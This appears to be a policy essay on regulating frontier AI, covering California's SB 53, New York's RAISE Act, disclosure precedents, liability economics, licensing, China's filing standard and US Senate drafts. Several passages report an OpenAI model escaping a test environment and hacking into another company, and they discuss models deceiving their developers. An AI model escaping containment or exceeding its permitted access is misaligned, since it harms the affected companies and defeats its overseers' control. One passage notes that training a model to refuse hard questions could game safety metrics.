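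The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) puts the main duties on developers that have used more than 10²⁶ operations to train a model and earn more than $500 million a year. They must publish frameworks covering ten subjects, including how they test for dangerous abilities, use outside assessors and protect their model weights. The law deals only with catastrophic risks, meaning more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, from a single incident, so developers don't have to publish anything about smaller risks, such as bad advice on home repairs.

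SB 53 requires a developer to follow the framework it has published, but it lets the developer decide which tests to run and doesn't set a standard of care. This gives the developer a reason to keep its promises, but also to make them vague. A false statement breaks the law only if it is material, and the developer has a defence if it made the statement in good faith and on reasonable grounds.

The maximum fine for one violation is $1 million, which is small for companies of this size. A developer that promised the $50 million test in the earlier example and then skipped it would save 50 times that amount. According to the California State Assembly's analysis of the bill, legislators cut the maximum from $10 million. They also narrowed some kinds of reportable incident to those that actually cause harm.

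The second change soon mattered, when OpenAI's model hacked into another company in July 2026. Pho (2026) reports in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that SB 53 did not apply. Under SB 53, losing control of a model counts as a critical safety incident only if someone dies or is injured, or if the model deceives its own developer in a way that makes a catastrophe more likely. Senator Wiener, who wrote the law, now considers this gap a mistake.

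New York started with a tougher law than California's, then moved closer to it. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* notes that the amendment cut the fines from $10 million and $30 million to $1 million and $3 million. The amended text, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, still goes further than SB 53 in some ways. It lets the new office write additional reporting rules and requires developers to pay for the office's work. Illinois has also passed a transparency law for frontier models, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

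*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) defends this approach as a way to gather evidence while nobody knows which rules would work. Companies design their own precautions and explain them, and government bodies check the explanations. The paper accepts that the checking is still weak, and that California needs better outside assessment and fuller reports of serious incidents. SB 53 requires developers to describe how they use outside assessors, but not to hire any. *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) reports that Governor Newsom signed further bills on independent audits in September 2026.

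The EU relies more on the regulator than on the public. Developers that sign the code's safety chapter send the AI Office a detailed report on each of their most powerful models, but they publish much less. The Commission can demand documents and test a model itself. Since August 2026, it has also been able to impose fines, including for misleading answers to its questions. A developer with $50 billion in revenue could be fined up to $1.5 billion, so even a 4% chance of being caught and fined in full would outweigh the cost of the $50 million test. Signing is voluntary, and Meta refused, but a developer that doesn't sign still has to comply with the AI Act some other way.

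### Restaurants, factories and stolen data

In 1998 Los Angeles County began requiring restaurants to display a hygiene grade of A, B or C in the window. *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (Jin and Leslie, 2003) compared the county with the rest of California. Inspection scores rose, customers began to prefer cleaner restaurants, and hospital admissions for food poisoning fell by about 20%. Customers switching to cleaner restaurants could not explain the whole drop in admissions, so Jin and Leslie concluded that the restaurants had become cleaner.

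This became the standard example of successful disclosure, but the health result has not held up. *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader, 2019) found that a large salmonella outbreak had struck Southern California shortly before the grades began, and that admissions then fell just as much in neighbouring counties that had not changed their grading. The higher scores also may not reflect better hygiene, since an inspector can spare a restaurant a B by overlooking a small fault. An AI developer's outside testers could face the same temptation, especially if the developer decides whether to invite them back.

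The Toxics Release Inventory is a closer parallel to SB 53 because companies report on themselves. Since the late 1980s, American factories have had to tell the government each year how much of certain chemicals they release, and the government publishes the figures. *Pollution as News* (Hamilton, 1995) found that companies lost an average of $4.1 million in stock market value on the day the first figures came out. *Information as Regulation* (Konar and Cohen, 1997) found that the companies with the largest falls in share price later cut their reported emissions more than others in their industry.

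Nationally, reported releases fell by almost half in about a decade, but actual releases fell by less. A factory doesn't have to report a chemical if it uses less than a certain amount. *What Do We Really Know?* (Bennear, 2008) estimates that factories dropping below this threshold could account for up to 40% of the reported decline in Massachusetts. *Assessing the Accuracy of Self-Reported Data* (De Marchi and Hamilton, 2006) compares companies' figures with government air monitor readings. Companies had reported large reductions in lead and nitric acid, but the readings showed no matching fall.

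Outsiders can test a finished AI model, but they can't easily check what a developer reports about how it trained the model.

Data-breach laws require a company to tell people when someone has stolen their personal information. American states adopted these laws at different times. *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?* (Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti, 2011) compares the states using reports to the Federal Trade Commission from 2002 to 2009, and estimates that the laws reduced identity theft caused by breaches by 6.1% on average. Companies may have improved their security to avoid the embarrassment of notifying customers. But customers who were notified could also cancel a card or watch their accounts, so the reduction does not show how much more careful companies became.

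Disclosure can also lead companies to avoid difficult cases instead of doing better work. Erlei and colleagues note that after health authorities published report cards on medical care, some providers selected their patients to improve their results. A developer that had to publish its rate of harmful medical answers could lower that rate by training its model to refuse the hardest questions.

### What AI companies disclose and whether it is accurate

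The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford and other universities compile, scores developers out of 100 on how much they reveal. In the 2025 edition, Wan, Klyman and colleagues gave 13 companies an average of 40, down from 58 the year before. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. The researchers changed their questions and the companies they covered, so the fall overstates how much less the average developer reveals. Companies were especially secretive about their training data and computing power, the subjects on which outsiders most need their help. The index measures openness rather than safety, so a company that trained its models carelessly could still score well by describing the training in detail.

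In 2023 the largest developers made voluntary safety promises to the White House. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored 16 companies on what they had publicly done to keep these promises. OpenAI scored highest at 83%, and the average was about 50%. Eleven of the 16 scored zero on promises to protect model weights. The scores were based only on public information, so some of the zeros may reflect secrecy about security rather than a broken promise.

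A developer can also publish an accurate statement that gives readers the wrong impression. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". A large speedup matters for safety because it may leave developers less time to understand and test each new model. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate in a confidential version was just under two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but it also considered it plausible that the true figure was above two.

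METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, read both versions of the report. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the models posed little catastrophic risk at the time, but finds that the public report understated the acceleration and that Anthropic's models may already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have informed readers better than "less than two".

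A fine for false statements would probably not have prevented this, because Anthropic's central estimate was below two. METR could correct the impression only because Anthropic had voluntarily let it see the confidential report. In an earlier review in May, METR (2026) concluded that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about this risk, partly because it relied on a small and poorly designed staff survey.

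Anthropic also controlled part of what METR could publish. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that the company redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative because, the company said, it could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose that there were redactions. Anthropic could have vetoed publication of a different October review, though it removed nothing, according to Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Neither rival developers nor an injured person's lawyer could learn much from these reports about how to train a model more safely.

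### When a test result becomes evidence

The cost of a repair partly determines how strongly liability discourages developers from looking for risks. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 10% chance that its model has a serious fault. A test costing $1 million would reveal the fault, and removing it would cost $30 million. If the fault remains, it will cause $50 million of harm. Testing costs society $4 million on average, including any repair, while not testing costs $5 million, so the developer should test.

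Now suppose victims have a 40% chance of winning damages if the developer never looked for the fault, but an 80% chance if they can give the court a report showing that the developer found the fault and released the model anyway.

| Developer's choice | Expected cost to the developer |
|---|---|
| Don't test | 10% × 40% × $50 million = $2 million |
| Test, and release the model with any fault it finds | $1 million + 10% × 80% × $50 million = $5 million |
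| Test, and remove any fault it finds | $1 million + 10% × $30 million = $4 million |

The developer saves $2 million by not testing. It prefers not to test because, if it found a fault, the threat of damages would make it pay for the repair. If the repair cost only $5 million, testing would cost $1.5 million on average and the developer would do it. Liability is therefore most likely to discourage tests for problems that are expensive to fix, such as those that require months of new training.

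Ramakrishnan adds that an unfavorable test result can also lead to punitive damages, because it shows that the company knew of the risk. Drug and chemical makers have the same reason to avoid such results, but regulators can often require them to test anyway. AI developers face much less regulation of this kind, and society depends heavily on them to discover the dangers of their own models.

He doubts that strict liability would solve the problem. Victims would still have to prove that the model caused their injury, and the developer would have even more to lose from evidence that it did. Suppose a developer is deciding whether to let anyone download a model that could help hackers. If it runs the model on its own servers, its logs may show who used the model for an attack. If hackers download a copy, victims may never find out which model the hackers used. Under negligence, a court could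 at least find the public release careless. Strict liability removes that deterrent, so it could favour the more dangerous form of release.

In *Catastrophic Liability*, Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) take a more hopeful view of documentation, arguing that detailed safety records protect responsible companies. They cite research on nuclear security in which judges, lawyers and insurers said that good records of how a company manages risk can greatly reduce its liability and make insurance easier to get. They also warn about the danger of ignoring problems, pointing to Japan's system for governing nuclear power before the 2011 Fukushima disaster, which encouraged people to overlook uncomfortable facts while formally following procedures.

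The two views are compatible because records help a developer that found and fixed a fault but hurt one that found a fault and did nothing. OpenAI's defence in the Raine case relies partly on its published safety scorecard, which it says shows that GPT-4o passed the company's mental health tests. If such scorecards persuade juries, developers will want more of them but will also prefer tests that their models are likely to pass.

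Confidential reporting could reduce developers' fear of creating evidence against themselves. California and New York both exempt incident reports from public-records requests, so lawyers can't use those requests to look for clients. With medical devices, public problem reports led to lawsuits and hidden ones did not, which suggests that confidentiality also weakens deterrence. A court might still order a developer to hand over its own copy of a report, so confidentiality may not reassure the developer's lawyers much.

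Ramakrishnan suggests four ways in which legislatures could make ignorance more expensive:

- A developer that loses a case would pay extra damages if it had not discovered and disclosed the harm, or at least made a reasonable effort to.
- It would also pay extra if it had not employed independent experts to investigate that kind of risk.
- After a catastrophe, its directors and senior managers would be personally liable if it had not used such experts.
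- The company and its managers would face penalties if it had left out a precaution that a comparable developer used and that might have prevented the catastrophe.

In the example, the developer would choose to test only if extra damages more than doubled the award, from $50 million to over $100 million. The requirement for independent experts might work better because a court can check it easily, but the experts would have to be truly independent. Ramakrishnan notes that many experts used to work for the leading developers, may still own shares in those companies, and depend on them for access to their models.

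Ramakrishnan's proposed rule about rivals' precautions would make disclosure more powerful, because a single developer that published a better training method could raise the legal risk for every comparable company that ignored it. Courts already have some freedom to demand more than common practice. Kierans and colleagues cite a 1932 case in which a court held a tugboat's owners liable for not carrying a working radio, although most tugboats had none. The rule would help with the problem Frakes and Jena found in medicine, that courts judge care by common practice. But a developer might also avoid publishing a new precaution for fear that a rival would respond by publishing an even more expensive one.

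Ramakrishnan does not expect any of these changes to be enough, because extra damages mean little to a company already bankrupted by a catastrophe. He concludes that the law must require frontier developers to investigate their models' dangers, and must let independent experts or officials check the work before anyone is hurt. In the example, a developer that had to run the $1 million test could no longer save money by staying ignorant, and once it found the fault, the threat of damages would give it a reason to pay for the repair.

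## Licensing and approval before release

A law that makes developers test their models can also forbid them to release a model until an official has accepted the results. This is called approval, and drug companies need it for each new medicine. A licence is broader because a company needs it to carry on an activity at all, such as running a nuclear power station.

Whether a rule covers training or only release matters for accidents inside a company. The OpenAI model that hacked into Hugging Face escaped from a test environment, so a rule about releases would not have stopped it. A licence to train large models could have set conditions on how OpenAI ran its tests.

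Licensing and approval requirements apply before anyone is hurt, while liability makes the developer pay afterwards. A developer that fails to meet them loses revenue rather than paying damages. In the earlier example, a developer with less than $5 billion in assets would skip a $50 million test under strict liability. If a regulator refused to approve untested models, a developer with $1 billion in assets would have to buy the test or give up the model's revenue, even if no victim would ever sue. But once the model has passed, approval alone gives the developer no reason to take more care.

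### When regulation works better than liability

*Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1983) compares liability with safety regulation on four points: who knows more about the risk, whether the injurer could pay for the harm, whether anyone would sue, and what each system costs to run. Liability works well when someone cuts down a tree in their garden. They know better than any official whether it might hit the neighbour's garage, they can afford the damage, and the neighbour will know whom to sue. Liability works much less well for a factory whose chemicals may cause cancer in thousands of people 20 years later.

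| | Everyday chatbot harm, such as bad medical advice | Catastrophe, such as an attack with an AI-designed pathogen |
|---|---|---|
| Who knows more about the risk? | Usually the developer | The developer knows the model, but officials may know more about weapons |
| Could the developer pay? | The largest could, but many start-ups could not | No |
| Would victims sue? | Some would, but many harms are small or hard to trace | Only if they could trace the attack to a model |
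| Which system costs less to run? | Probably liability | Liability, unless the catastrophe happens |

For everyday harms, the developer's knowledge is a strong argument for liability. People ask chatbots about plumbing, divorce and medication doses, and no regulator could write a sensible rule for every question. The developer can see which answers go wrong and retrain the model. But people who are harmed may not sue, so a few simple requirements, such as testing medical answers, could still help.

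Shavell cites estimates that, under liability, legal fees and other expenses come to a dollar or more for every dollar that victims receive. However, these costs arise mostly after an accident, whereas a regulator has to inspect companies even if nothing goes wrong. *Product Safety Regulation and the Law of Torts* therefore favours tort law for very unlikely events, but regulation where companies are too poor to pay for the harm.

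An AI catastrophe is unlikely, which favors liability, but a developer could not pay for one, which favors review before release. The developer's inability to pay seems more important. Suppose officials review ten models a year at $20 million each, and this lowers the yearly chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe from 1% to 0.9%. The reviews cost $200 million a year and prevent $1 billion of expected harm. Relying on liability alone would save the cost of the reviews, but victims could not collect the damages from the developer.

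### Why using both can work better

A regulator often has to set one standard for companies that pose very different risks. *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell, 1983) gives an example in which an accident would cause between $10,000 and $100,000 of harm, depending on the injurer. Each injurer knows its own figure, but the regulator knows only the average. The best single standard requires every injurer to spend $86.12 on care, which is the right amount for one that would cause $55,000 of harm, too much for those that would cause less, and too little for those that would cause more.

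Liability makes the more dangerous injurers spend more on precautions, but not enough if they may escape a lawsuit or be unable to pay for the harm. Shavell therefore combined liability with a minimum safety standard.

| Injurer's assets | Chance of a lawsuit after harm | Best minimum spending on care | Who spends more than the minimum? |
|---|---|---|---|
| $80,000 | 90% | $70 | Those who would cause more than about $13,000 of harm |
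| $70,000 | 65% | $76 | Those who would cause more than about $31,000 of harm |
| $60,000 | 50% | $86.12 | Nobody |

When liability works well, the regulator can set a low minimum standard and rely on the threat of lawsuits to make developers take further care, but when it works badly, the standard itself has to require all the care needed. Everyday harms from the leading developers' models are closer to the first row of the table, and catastrophes are closer to the last.

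A minimum is also more useful if companies underestimate a danger that the regulator understands. Shavell adds a hidden risk to the example with $80,000 of assets. Injurers expect it to add $10,000 to the harm, and if they are right, the best minimum is $70. If the regulator knows that it will add $20,000, the best minimum rises to $81. A minimum could likewise require the worthwhile precaution that the developer in the SB 1047 example skipped because it put the chance of a disaster ten times too low. But this depends on officials understanding the risk better than the developer does, and for many AI risks they may not.

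Kolstad, Ulen and Johnson (1990), in *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation*, also argue for using both liability and regulation, but for a different reason. In their model, companies can pay damages and victims sue, but nobody knows how much care a court will demand under negligence.

Suppose each week of testing costs a developer $2 million. The eighth week cuts the expected harm by $2.2 million, from $12.2 million to $10 million, but a ninth would cut it by only $1.8 million, to $8.2 million, so eight weeks would be best for society. The developer pays for an accident if a court decides it should have tested for longer.

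| What the court might require (all lengths equally likely) | Legal minimum | How long the developer tests |
|---|---|---|
| 7 to 9 weeks | None | 9 weeks |
| 0 to 16 weeks | None | 7 weeks |
| 0 to 16 weeks | 4 weeks | 8 weeks |
| 0 to 16 weeks | 8 weeks | More than 8 weeks |

If a developer knows roughly how much testing a court will require, it tests for slightly too long, because one more week makes it safe from claims. If the court's standard could be almost anything, another week protects the developer much less, so it stops too soon. A four-week minimum corrects this early stopping, even though the developer was already testing for seven weeks. The minimum means a court won't accept less than four weeks, which makes a stricter standard more likely.

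The legal minimum should therefore usually be lower than the amount of care society wants. The 1987 version of Kolstad and colleagues' paper mentions genetic engineering as a new technology whose legal standard was very uncertain, as AI's is today. But where negligence law already makes companies too careful, a minimum makes the problem worse. Ewerhart and Schmitz (1998), in *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation*, had to add an assumption to complete Kolstad and colleagues' proof.

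The result also depends on courts being willing to hold a developer liable even when it has met the minimum. If they accepted four weeks of testing as enough, the developer would cut its testing from seven weeks to four. (Laufer and colleagues found that a weak minimum can also backfire when it applies only to deployers.) Kolstad and colleagues wrote that no court at the time accepted compliance with a regulator's standard as a complete defence. Since the *Riegel* ruling, however, approval has protected makers of the riskiest medical devices from many claims.

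Schwartzstein and Shleifer would sometimes let compliance with a safety standard replace liability and sometimes only reduce the damages, because fear of lawsuits may keep an innovation off the market even if it benefits many people besides the company. For AI, replacing liability entirely would raise the same problem as the full immunity in an early version of SB 813, because developers would gain little from safety work beyond the standard.

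### Drugs and heart stents

American drug companies had long had to show that a medicine was safe, and in 1962 Congress also made them prove that it worked. In a 1973 study, the economist Sam Peltzman counted about 42 drugs based on a new chemical each year from 1951 to 1962, but only about 16 a year from 1963 to 1970. According to Reason's *Spotlight* (1976), a sympathetic magazine profile, he found that the law had doubled the cost of developing a drug without reducing the share of drugs that didn't work. He estimated the net cost of the sickness and death that the missing drugs could have prevented at $300 million to $400 million a year.

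Drug development also became much slower, going from a couple of years in the early 1960s to most of a decade by 1976, according to a history of drug approval from the Cato Institute, a think tank that generally opposes regulation.

Peltzman's conclusions were controversial. McGuire, Nelson and Spavins responded in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1975), published in the same journal as his study. A 1977 essay in the Cato Institute's archive describes the "exceedingly chilly reception" that policymakers and their advisers gave to attempts to weigh the costs and benefits of drug approval.

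The fall in new drugs is hard to dismiss because it came suddenly after 1962. But Congress passed the law after thalidomide, a sedative, had caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies, and the scandal itself may have made companies and doctors more cautious. The disasters that approval prevented are much harder to count, and eight years is a short time to look for rare ones. Any early assessment of approval for AI models would have the same problem.

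Heart stents, small tubes that hold arteries open, provide a better comparison because the United States required more testing of them than the European Union did. In *Regulating Innovation with Uncertain Quality*, Grennan and Town (2020) combined data from both markets with a model of how testing affects buyers and manufacturers. More testing gave buyers better information about quality, but it also cost more and delayed new products. They estimate that the American rules were about as strict as they should have been, and that Europe would have gained from more testing. In an earlier version of the paper, they put the possible European gain at 20% of the total benefit to buyers and sellers.

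These findings are evidence that stricter approval doesn't always do more harm than good. They are weaker evidence that approval makes companies design safer products, because much of the benefit came from buyers learning which stents were good. Grennan and Town also found that monitoring devices after release could increase the benefits. Such monitoring is probably even more important for AI, because people use chatbots in ways that no reviewer tried.

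The harm from delaying a release depends heavily on the product. *Peltzman Revisited* found that faster vaccine approval during the COVID-19 pandemic in 2020 had unprecedented net benefits. A developer may replace an AI model within months, so a three-month review could take up much of the model's useful life. Delaying a slightly better chatbot does little harm if users can keep using the old one, but delaying a model that could speed up medical research might do a great deal.

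### China's filing rules

China's system comes closest to requiring approval among those that already apply to AI. If a generative AI service could shape public opinion, the company must file it with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, before offering it to the public. According to Conventus Law's *The Basic Requirements for the Security of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, the binding rules are the Interim Measures of 2023, and technical standards add the details.

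The current standard, GB/T 45654-2025, took effect on 1 November 2025, according to PAI Platform's *China GB/T45654-2025 (Generative AI Security Standard)*. It is officially only a recommendation. But the consultancy Tech Jack Solutions explains that companies have to follow it in practice because the regulator uses it to assess filings. It lists these thresholds:

| What the company tests | Size of the test | Pass mark |
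|---|---|---|
| Training data, with software | 10% of the data | More than 98% acceptable |
| The service's answers | 1,000 questions | At least 90% acceptable |
| Questions the service should refuse | 300 questions from a list of at least 500 | At least 95% refused |

People also check 4,000 pieces of training data by hand. Under the standard's 2024 predecessor, a piece passed only if it contained none of 31 listed risks, according to AGORA's translation, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Technical Documentation)*. Geopolitechs' *China further clarifies security requirement for GAI service providers* reports that under an October 2023 draft, companies were to blacklist any source with more than 5% illegal or inappropriate content.

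The limits on training data are unusual because they apply directly to training. A company whose data fails has to change what it trains on, while one that fails the refusal test could add a filter. The American disclosure laws don't limit training data.

The thresholds are better suited to common problems than to catastrophic ones. If one document in a million explained how to make a dangerous pathogen, a random check of 4,000 documents would have only a 0.4% chance of finding it. If a service refused 95% of dangerous requests and each attempt were independent, someone who tried 20 times would have a 64% chance of getting an answer.

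Passing doesn't show that the standard made a company's model safer, since the company might have filtered the same material anyway. China may not be able to enforce the stricter requirements while its developers compete fiercely and release new models quickly, according to *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), a translation from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University.

In a draft of a related standard on training data, translated in CSET's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2024), "safety" also includes censoring criticism of Communist Party rule. A government that can block the release of models can use that power to protect itself as well as the public.

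### Proposals in Congress

The US proposal that comes closest to requiring approval before release is a draft from a group of senators led by John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) relays a September 2026 Reuters report on the draft. Developers of the most advanced models would have a duty to design them with the aim of preventing catastrophes. The government could block the release of a model it judged unsafe, and the developer could challenge the decision in a federal court. The senators had not published a text by mid-September and were still discussing how much power the government should have.

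An approval requirement and a power to block releases have different effects when the government does nothing. Suppose developers finish 20 advanced models in a year and officials have time to examine only five. Under an approval rule, the other 15 have to wait, but if officials only have the power to block releases, developers can release them without a review.

Other proposals from 2026 would give the government less control over releases:

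- **The Great American AI Act.** This draft by representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan would require audits of the leading developers twice a year, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). It would also suspend state laws on AI development for three years. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that a safety group thought it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.
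- **A "kill switch" bill.** Representative Ted Lieu's bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). Such an order would come too late for an open-weight model that people had already downloaded.
- **The FRONTIER Act.** Restrepo (2026), in *The FRONTIER Act Explained*, describes this House bill as potentially the first comprehensive national framework for overseeing frontier AI.

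The Senate draft would combine a duty of care with control over releases, an approach similar to the one the economic models support. It would also override state AI laws. If that blocked state lawsuits without creating a federal right to sue, it would weaken liability.

### Capture, delay and entry

Critics of licensing often warn about capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the companies it is supposed to control. Peltzman later developed a general theory of regulation, and Chicago Booth's *Unintended Consequences* quotes his view that every identifiable group "contains winners and losers". A large AI developer could therefore gain from a licensing rule that was expensive for the industry, as long as the rule hurt smaller rivals more.

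The senators disagree mainly about who should run the safety tests, which affects how easily developers could influence the results. Klobuchar wants developers to work with government experts to test and verify their models. A regulator that relied on the developers' own tests would learn mainly what the developers chose to measure. But government testers may also lack independence if, like many outside experts, they used to work for those developers.

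Regulators may also be too slow, even if nobody has captured them. An official who approves a dangerous model can expect public blame, while people who would have benefited from a delayed model may never know it. Suppose a three-month review costs users $1.5 billion in lost benefits and lowers the chance of an accident from 1% to 0.5%. If the accident would cost $1 trillion, the review prevents $5 billion of expected harm and is worth the delay. If the accident would cost $10 billion, the review prevents only $50 million of expected harm and isn't worth the delay. This is a good reason to require approval only for the most dangerous models and leave ordinary chatbot harms mainly to liability.

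Such a limit would also protect most start-ups from the cost of approval. A $20 million approval process would add 2% to the cost of a $1 billion model but 40% to that of a $50 million one. Reuters named only Google, Anthropic and OpenAI as American companies with models advanced enough for the Senate bill to cover. A new competitor would face the process once its models became as capable as theirs, and some investors might refuse to fund it for that reason. The Texas bonds cost more for drillers with poor records, but a fixed approval cost would keep out careful start-ups as well as careless ones.
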